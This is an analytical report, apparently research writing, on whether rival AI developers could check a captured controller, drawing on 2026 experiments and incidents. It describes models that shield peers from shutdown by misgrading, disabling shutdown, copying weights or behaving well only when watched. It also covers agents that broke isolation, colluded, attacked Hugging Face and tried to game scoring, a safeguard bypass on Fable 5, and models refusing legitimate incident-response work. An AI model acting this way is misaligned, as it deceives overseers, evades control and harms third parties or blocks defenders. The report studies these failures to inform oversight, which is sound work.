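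Researchers have since made tests of defence more demanding. *CWE-bench*, published in October 2026, tests whether agents can find and repair flaws in real software without being told where the flaws are. A repair counts only if it blocks the attack and the program still works. Agents differ in which types of flaw they can handle, how much they cost and how much they gain from trying again, so an agent's overall score can hide serious gaps. The benchmark has 100 public tasks and 150 secret ones, so that future agents can be tested on problems that were not in their training data.

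CWE-bench has no live attacker, just as many tests of attack have no live defender. When an agent breaks into an unguarded network, the test doesn't show whether it would have succeeded against a defender who could notice it, repair the flaw or disconnect the affected machine. Attack scores on unguarded targets could rise from 10% to 80% while real break-ins became rarer, if defenders' systems improved even faster. Such tests cannot show whether offence or defence has the advantage, but they help measure the danger to organisations that have no AI defending them.

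### Models that protect a colleague

The company head's rivals also need systems that will report what they find. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in six scenarios to see whether they would assess another AI agent honestly if the result could lead to that agent's shutdown. Some of the models protected the other agent, more often when they had worked well with it before. Potter and colleagues call this peer preservation.

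In one scenario, a model grades a year of another agent's financial results. The figures show steady losses, so company rules require the lowest grade, which triggers that agent's shutdown. In other scenarios, the model has access to the shutdown settings or to the files containing the agent's trained parameters. The researchers counted how often a model gave misleading assessments, disabled the shutdown, moved the files to safety, or behaved honestly only when it believed someone was watching.

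*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested models from five developers: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. It ran each combination of model, scenario and past relationship 50 times. In most scenarios, models again protected a peer more when their past relationship with it was better. The tendency is therefore not unique to one company's training, which is some evidence that different developers' systems share faults.

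The size of the effect is much less certain. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. With 50 runs in each experiment, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 20 points. Potter and colleagues got different results when they reran their own test on Gemini, so Google may also have changed the model.

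The replication also included a comparison similar to the test of bounded misalignment that compares how a monitor treats a human and an AI. It gave four models the same task with the AI agent replaced by a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, so they were probably not showing a special loyalty to other AI systems, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest difference.

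This result supports Barak's view that models do not pursue a secret common cause, but another finding is harder to reconcile with it. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 acted to save another agent's files, it recognised in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification. The model had not misunderstood its task, and the task gave it no reason to protect anyone. Barak could reply that the model was responding to a colleague's situation, which the researchers had set up, and not following a long-term plan of its own.

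The experiments also did not test whether a model that gives a poor performer a generous grade to protect it from shutdown would cover up a coup plot. It might still report an agent that was preparing one. The experiments do suggest that a monitor should have no history of cooperation with the system it watches. A rival company's model would meet that condition more easily than one from the same company, which is an advantage of having several developers. This would not solve the problem completely, because the models gave some protection even to agents with which they had worked badly.

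Models sometimes refused openly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in particular declined some tasks on the grounds that shutting down another agent was unethical. A refusal is easier for a controller to deal with than a false report, because she knows she needs another monitor. But if every available monitor refused, she would have to do the work herself.

More capable models may be less protective. Across five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, protection fell as size increased, though not at every step. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less so. Developers therefore can't assume that letting a monitor reason for longer will make it more honest.

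Size may have this effect because larger models are better at recognising tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so safety tests can miss dangerous behaviour. A model that honestly grades a colleague in a fictional office may act differently when the shutdown is real. Similarly, a model that recognises Payne's games as fiction might start a nuclear war that it would not recommend to a real president.

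Safety training may also change how a model protects others without making it less likely to do so. The replication followed OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct stayed roughly constant across these versions, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But the rate of moving files to safety fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving honestly only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that checked only for moved files would have seen a large improvement. The replication followed only one small model this way, so the pattern may not hold for others.

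### Private channels between agents

An agent can also help another by working with it against the rest of the group. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested this with 19 models. Agents had to cooperate on tasks such as moving patients between hospitals or dividing up work on software. The researchers could calculate how well the group could have done and how much each agent lost compared with its best option. They gave two of the agents a private channel without suggesting any improper use for it.

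With 11 of the 19 models, the pair gained an advantage over the other agents compared with games without a private channel. The pair's messages showed clear signs of collusion for only 2 models. When the researchers told the pair to put their own joint interest first, both counts rose to 15.

The result without instructions could easily be due to chance. If a private channel made no difference, random variation would still give the pair an advantage with about half of the models. The pair would have an advantage with at least 11 of 19 models about a third of the time, and with at least 15 only about 1% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can collude when told to, but poor evidence that they tend to start colluding by themselves.

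Even a real advantage could have an innocent cause. A private channel gives two agents more opportunities to talk as well as more secrecy, and Nakamura and colleagues say they can't fully separate these effects. In one of their examples, two agents use the channel only to avoid taking on the same job. A fairer comparison would give the pair an extra channel that everyone else could read.

The captured controller could order her systems to cooperate with a rival's system against that rival, rather than wait for the systems to collude spontaneously. The rival's system would refuse if it obeyed only its own controller. Rivals would be in more danger if they had bought their systems from her and those systems were secretly loyal to her. The results from experiments in which AI agents were given instructions are most relevant to that case.

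Collusion also depended on which agents took part. In the hospital task, a coalition that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually succeeded, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. By analogy, rivals might have more to fear from one disloyal system at a chip supplier or cloud company than from several elsewhere. Some models planned in their messages to collude but then acted normally, so rivals would need to check what systems do as well as what they write.

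In another experiment, several agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague, such as that he would be away all week. Other agents' likelihood of believing it rose roughly in proportion to the number who repeated it. This supports the worry that one AI warning of a plot might lose an argument to eight that deny it. But all the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and the false belief harmed the group's overall performance less than it harmed the accuracy of its beliefs.

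Two simple safeguards, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, both reduced collusion significantly. The company head's rivals could similarly compare what each system reported about her chips and training runs with shared evidence from suppliers and electricity companies.

Most of these tests used teams built from a single model, so they don't show whether Claude would collude with GPT or Gemini, which matters most for a check by rivals. Mixed teams could collude less, because agents with the same training may predict one another more easily. But mixed teams could collude just as much if their developers had trained them in similar ways. Running the same tasks with models from every pair of developers would help to distinguish these possibilities.

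### Removing one captured holder

None of these experiments gives several players comparable and obedient AI, has someone capture one of the players, and measures whether the others remove her. *Intelligence Rising* comes closest, with four teams, secret actions and rivals who attack a leader. But its teams are racing for AI from the start, and nobody has to work out whether a familiar colleague has changed sides.

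Researchers could adapt it by having the facilitator secretly give one team a new aim, such as ruling alone, before some of the games. The other teams would receive imperfect alarms about all four teams. In the remaining games, no team would be captured, but false alarms would still occur. The researchers could then measure how often the rivals removed a captured team, how long it took, how much damage it did, and how often they attacked an innocent team. They could also vary the number of teams, the size of the lead and whether everyone used the same adviser.

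Such a study would need about 90 games of each version to distinguish reliably between one in which rivals succeed half the time and one in which they succeed 70% of the time. The 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* took almost 200 hours, so 180 similar games would take more than 800. Language models could play them much faster, but the results would then depend on the models' behavior, while the theory that rivals act as a check concerns what the AIs' controllers would order. People could instead make the decisions and have AI agents carry them out. Even then, players would know that a failed attack could not kill them, so the study would reveal failures of detection and coordination better than it would measure the courage of real leaders.

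## Observation: how evenly advanced AI was distributed in 2026

Rivals can check a captured controller only if their AI is comparable to hers. In 2026 several developers had models of similar ability, and people could download open-weight models only a few months behind. Far fewer actors had enough chips to run such models in large numbers. In June, an order from the US government led one company to withdraw its two newest models worldwide, three days after releasing them.

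### The gap between models

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch reports that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. At the end of 2025, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within a few points of one another, so the leader was at most a few months ahead. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months, or roughly five points at 15 points a year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

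These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. If the leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival who seems four months behind is really seven months behind. With AI labour doubling every four months, the lead-time formula would then give the leader 3.4 times the rival's AI labour, instead of twice.

A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in performance. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers compared its hacking ability with that of leading closed models in July 2026:

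| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Recent browser-engine flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |

Repeated attempts could make up for some of this gap. If attempts are independent, ten attempts by Kimi K3 would complete the network attack at least once about 65% of the time, roughly as often as a single attempt by one of the strongest closed models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack of this kind cost only about £65. But it also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect, so each failure would give the defenders another chance to notice. Repetition would help much less with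 the browser flaws, because Kimi K3 never fully exploited one.

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The ordinary version that customers rent might refuse the task, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An open-weight model can therefore score lower in tests and still be more useful to an attacker. That attacker could be a criminal or a coalition trying to disable the company head's data centres.

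### Chips and data centres

Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each holder can run. That depends on chips, and a few companies dominate every stage of their supply. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips in Taiwan. By Epoch's count in early 2026, chips designed by Nvidia supplied more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Many users rent chips from cloud companies. Synergy Research Group estimated in mid-2025 that Amazon had 30% of the market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

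Most large data centres are in the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares countries by the computing power of their large AI chip clusters. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world total and China 15%. These shares are rough because the underlying data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. If they are right, and both countries had the same model, the United States could run about five times as many copies as China.

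Several companies share the American total. Each could hold less than 20%, the most any one holder can have if Barak's condition is to survive a capture, even though the country as a whole holds far more. But all of them are subject to the same government, so they count as separate rivals if someone captures the head of one company, but perhaps not if someone captures the head of state.

Having a model, having the computing power to use it at scale and being able to keep using it are different things. Anyone may download Kimi K3, for example, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, one copy takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than any single AI chip has, so running it takes a group of expensive chips. Whether a holder can keep using a model depends on who else can interfere:

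| How an actor uses AI | What it controls | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Pays to use a closed model over the internet | Its own data and instructions | The developer, the cloud company or their governments |
| Runs an open-weight model on rented chips | A copy of the model | The cloud company or the governments that regulate it |
| Runs an open-weight model on its own chips | The copy and the chips | Nobody quickly, though suppliers can withhold newer chips and models |
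| Develops a closed model in rented data centres | The model and the method of training it | The cloud company or the governments that regulate it |

A newspaper or court that pays to use Claude or ChatGPT may have excellent AI, but it isn't an independent check on the model's developer or the US government.

Access to rented chips became less secure in November 2026 for companies based in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to those companies. The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, wants to stop them from training advanced models on American technology. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US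 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also removed a control on exporting the trained parameters of closed models, which the government had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Chinese company can still copy an open-weight model, but it may have fewer chips to run it on.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could also restrict other countries' access to its companies' future models, which would hurt those that rely on Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against American pressure.

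Few countries can avoid this dependence by training their own leading models, because the cost has grown two to three and a half times each year. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller countries can realistically control how and where they run models, especially if neighbours pool their chips. Such a group might defend itself against a captured controller with models a few months old, but it could not keep pace if the controller's progress accelerated.

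### Models that only some people may use

Developers also kept their strongest models from most people. The few users of Claude Mythos Preview included the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, who use such models to find and fix flaws in important software. By June 2026, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). OpenAI limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, to a small group of testers. The security reason in both cases was that a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

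The restrictions help potential counterweights in one way, because when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update becomes safer, including rivals who never see the model. Until then, the developer and its partners know about flaws that nobody else does. Someone who captured the developer then could have thousands of serious flaws to exploit, and rivals outside the programme would have no comparable tool for finding them first. If the AI Security Institute's estimate is right, open-weight models would give rivals such a tool within four to seven months, but by then the developer may have a stronger one.

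### What the June export directive did

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

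The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

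Anthropic disputes how dangerous the finding was. In its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is correct, the order took away an ability that attackers could still get elsewhere. The finding would then resemble the false alarms in the earlier example of rivals who monitor one another, except that the government acted on this one within days.

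Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. In a letter seen by Axios, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went back to a set of approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

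The licence requirement of 12 June therefore no longer applies to either model, but the government could try to issue another. The June letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about foreign military intelligence, not on the control on trained parameters that the government removed in November. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown doubts that the Act and the rules cover access to a running model, because the department had long advised that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on similar grounds.

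Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department for the criteria and evidence behind its decision, and for the name of whoever could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

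The security case for acting this fast is that waiting for a formal rule could be disastrous if a widely available model really let thousands of people break into computers. But the order also took the models away from defenders. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift it. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

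An order like this would be a poor way to contain the company head, because it stops outsiders from using a model but doesn't stop the developer. The licence requirement did not cover Anthropic's American employees, so the company could in principle have kept using both models internally. The same order against a captured company would leave its head with exclusive access to her best systems. To contain her, the government would have to shut down her data centres or take them over.

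The power would be more useful to a captured head of state. She could deny the best models to allied governments and to anyone at home who was not on her approved list. She might not need a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Mayer Brown and Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable, but it complied. Within one month, the same government had influenced who could use the newest models of two competing developers.

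### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had resisted the same government earlier in the year. The Pentagon was already using Claude in classified systems. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose. Nobody has shown that any official involved was captured, so the dispute is evidence about whether a supplier can hold out against a powerful customer, not about how a coup would go.

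According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to accept the language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

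Other suppliers were ready to replace Anthropic. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work in February. On the evening of 27 February, the day the Pentagon's deadline expired, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said its contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If those limits hold in practice, Anthropic's refusal may still have made it easier for a competitor to obtain similar ones.

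The change of supplier took longer. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work that involved Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after the refusal, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Much of the work is secret, so outsiders can't tell how well the replacements do it.

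Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In the spring, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation during an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her injunction blocked the broader ban. But the Pentagon had also designated the company under another law, and in September the appeals court upheld that designation two to one.

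The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, but one judge disagreed. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

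Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. The appeals court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This dependence on the supplier is also why Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties in military systems. A model that sometimes refuses the government protects the public if the government is captured, but the same refusals endanger the public if the supplier is captured.

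Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing, a record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The California injunction also helped by preventing the government from barring every defence contractor from dealing with the company. A supplier that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income, or that worked in a country without independent courts, would have found it much harder to refuse.

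Anthropic's refusal kept its technology out of some uses and delayed the Pentagon, but competition among suppliers made the refusal easier to bypass, because a customer needs only one willing supplier. If each supplier had an independent 50% chance of refusing a demand, a customer with one possible supplier would fail half the time, while a customer with four would fail only about 6% of the time. Each supplier also has a financial reason to take a contract that another has lost. All the capable suppliers would have to refuse together to block the customer, perhaps under an agreement like those developers have discussed for slowing AI development.

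A sole supplier could have blocked the Pentagon. But the government would have had a stronger reason to take the company over, and anyone who captured the company would have controlled all of the army's AI. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, protects an army against a captured supplier. But if the head of state has been captured, having several suppliers lets her give the work to whichever one agrees to do it.

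## Observation: what the AI incidents of 2026 showed about rivals as a check

Anthropic and the Pentagon each knew whom they were dealing with. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and neither company knew at the time who was responsible.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI, or any other developer in the 2026 incidents, was captured. The agents did things their controllers had not intended, and no rival removed a controller. The incidents are therefore evidence about how people notice an attack, whether developers share faults and how well rivals coordinate, but not about whether rivals could depose a captured controller.

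### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

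Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. The agents gained nothing either way, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

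OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who handled a later alarm did not know how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the test |
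| 5 July | A second alarm followed after agents overloaded a shared service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and removed the intruders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | It did not know whose AI was responsible |
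| 19–20 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face, the victim, recognised the attack before the developer did. Its security system uses language models to pick out suspicious events, which is how the company found the intrusion. It then had AI agents work through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which it says took hours instead of days.

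Finding out who was responsible took longer than the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a reconstruction in which the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, about four and a half days. OpenAI identified its agents a week later, about eight weeks after one of its teams had seen similar misconduct. The Japanese revolt of 1936 and the Soviet coup of 1991 were both shorter than the attack. Plotters who moved that fast could finish before anyone knew whom to act against.

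The two companies worked out the answer together. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help.

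A captured company head who had ordered the attack would not cooperate like this. Her rivals would have to rely on clues such as the server's name, which she could remove or replace with a competitor's.

It is less clear who stopped the attack. Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the agents from its systems and rebuilt the affected machines. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had stopped running early on 12 July, though they don't know why, and that messages became much rarer towards the end of the 13th. OpenAI began to halt the test only on 19 July. By then its agents had attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. Neither company was acting as a rival, since Hugging Face was defending itself and OpenAI was stopping its own agents.

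Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. The company already had some of the information in May, but the people who handled the alarm in July didn't recognise its importance. Four competing organisations would probably share such information less readily than two teams in one company.

Better monitoring might have been enough. After the incident, OpenAI ran the monitoring system from its commercial products on records of the attack and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This fits Barak's view that one model can monitor another, even within a single company. However, OpenAI was testing its own monitor on an attack it already knew about.

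The outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI also gave the investigators unusually high usage limits for this analysis, so they apparently relied on OpenAI's models to examine its agents. That was reasonable while the company wanted to know what had happened. But if the models were secretly loyal to the company's head, they could hide evidence from the investigators relying on them.

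### AI that refused to help the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models rented over the internet. Its requests contained real attack commands, so the suppliers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

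Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Fortune (2026) noted that its use of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack.

The suppliers' restrictions therefore hindered the defenders but not the attackers, because OpenAI had switched off its own safeguards for the test. Every developer has this advantage over its customers, since it can run its models without the limits it places on everyone else. The company head could attack with an unrestricted model while the models her victims rented refused to examine the evidence. If the victims rented from her company, she might also be able to read their findings.

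Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and to check it before they need it. It does not want suppliers to drop their safeguards. Suppliers could also approve trusted defenders in advance, as they do for their strongest cyber models, but a captured supplier could cancel the approval when defenders most need it.

GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the model behind the attack, but it could still reconstruct what had happened. This is encouraging for actors a few months behind the leader. But understanding an attack is easier than preventing one, and by then the agents had copied private code and taken control of some of Hugging Face's systems. The spread of such models will also help attackers. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon.

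### Similar failures at several developers

Anthropic's models also broke out of tests and into outside organisations' systems, and METR later investigated those incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

One possible shared cause is the way developers train their models. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, occurs in all current leading language models. In an example it gives from its own training, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it gained access to the stored original and copied it. The agent received a high reward, so the training made such behaviour more likely. Other developers who reward models for passing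 automatic checks run the same risk, and the nine-system example shows how much protection people lose when faults have a shared source.

Developers also test their models in similar ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their models hacking tasks, and at both companies the barrier around the test failed. A developer that never ran such tests might have models with the same tendency but no incidents to report. Test conditions can also bring out behaviour that customers would rarely see. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

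A shared contractor does not seem to explain the Hugging Face attack. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that OpenAI said the attack was separate from incidents involving Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. The attack also started in a test OpenAI ran itself. A shared contractor could still link other incidents, since one badly sealed test environment could let out several developers' models.

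Even if every developer had an incident, that would not prove a shared cause. If each of five developers has an independent 50% chance of an incident in a given year, all five will have one only about 3% of the time, so incidents at all five would point strongly to a common cause. But if each has a 90% chance, all five will have one 59% of the time by coincidence. Companies' disclosures also aren't independent of one another. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes "a wave of admissions" after the attack on Hugging Face, so some companies may have reported incidents that they would otherwise have kept quiet or never looked for.

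METR has proposed that companies find out more directly by logging every such incident and investigating how the most serious ones arose from training and from the conditions in which the models worked. Ideally, independent researchers would do this or check the results. If investigators traced incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to the same kind of reward, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

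A check by rivals depends mainly on whether other developers' systems would work when people needed them. The events of July are somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that models can share a fault without all becoming useless at once. If OpenAI is right about all leading models, GLM-5.2 may well have had a tendency to cheat too, yet Hugging Face used it successfully on a task it could complete honestly. Anthropic's models refused much of the work, but they did not join the attack.

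The agents' influence on one another is more worrying. Two OpenAI models took part in the attack, and agents adopted goals from messages that others had left. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway. When one agent hesitated because it thought it should not harm a real company, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

If agents from different developers could reach one another like this, they might fail together even if their training had nothing in common. Rivals would want to stop a monitor from following instructions in the messages it reads, but this is difficult because the monitor has to read them to find out what the other system is doing.

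### What rivals promised, and what they did

The incidents also led competitors to promise more openness and restraint. The letter that AI employees had signed in July did not bind their employers, but on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

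Later that month, the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected in an open letter to embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company under review. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also in early talks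 with Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not deliver until 16 November, and it delivered less than Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may interview. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

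Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors may ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

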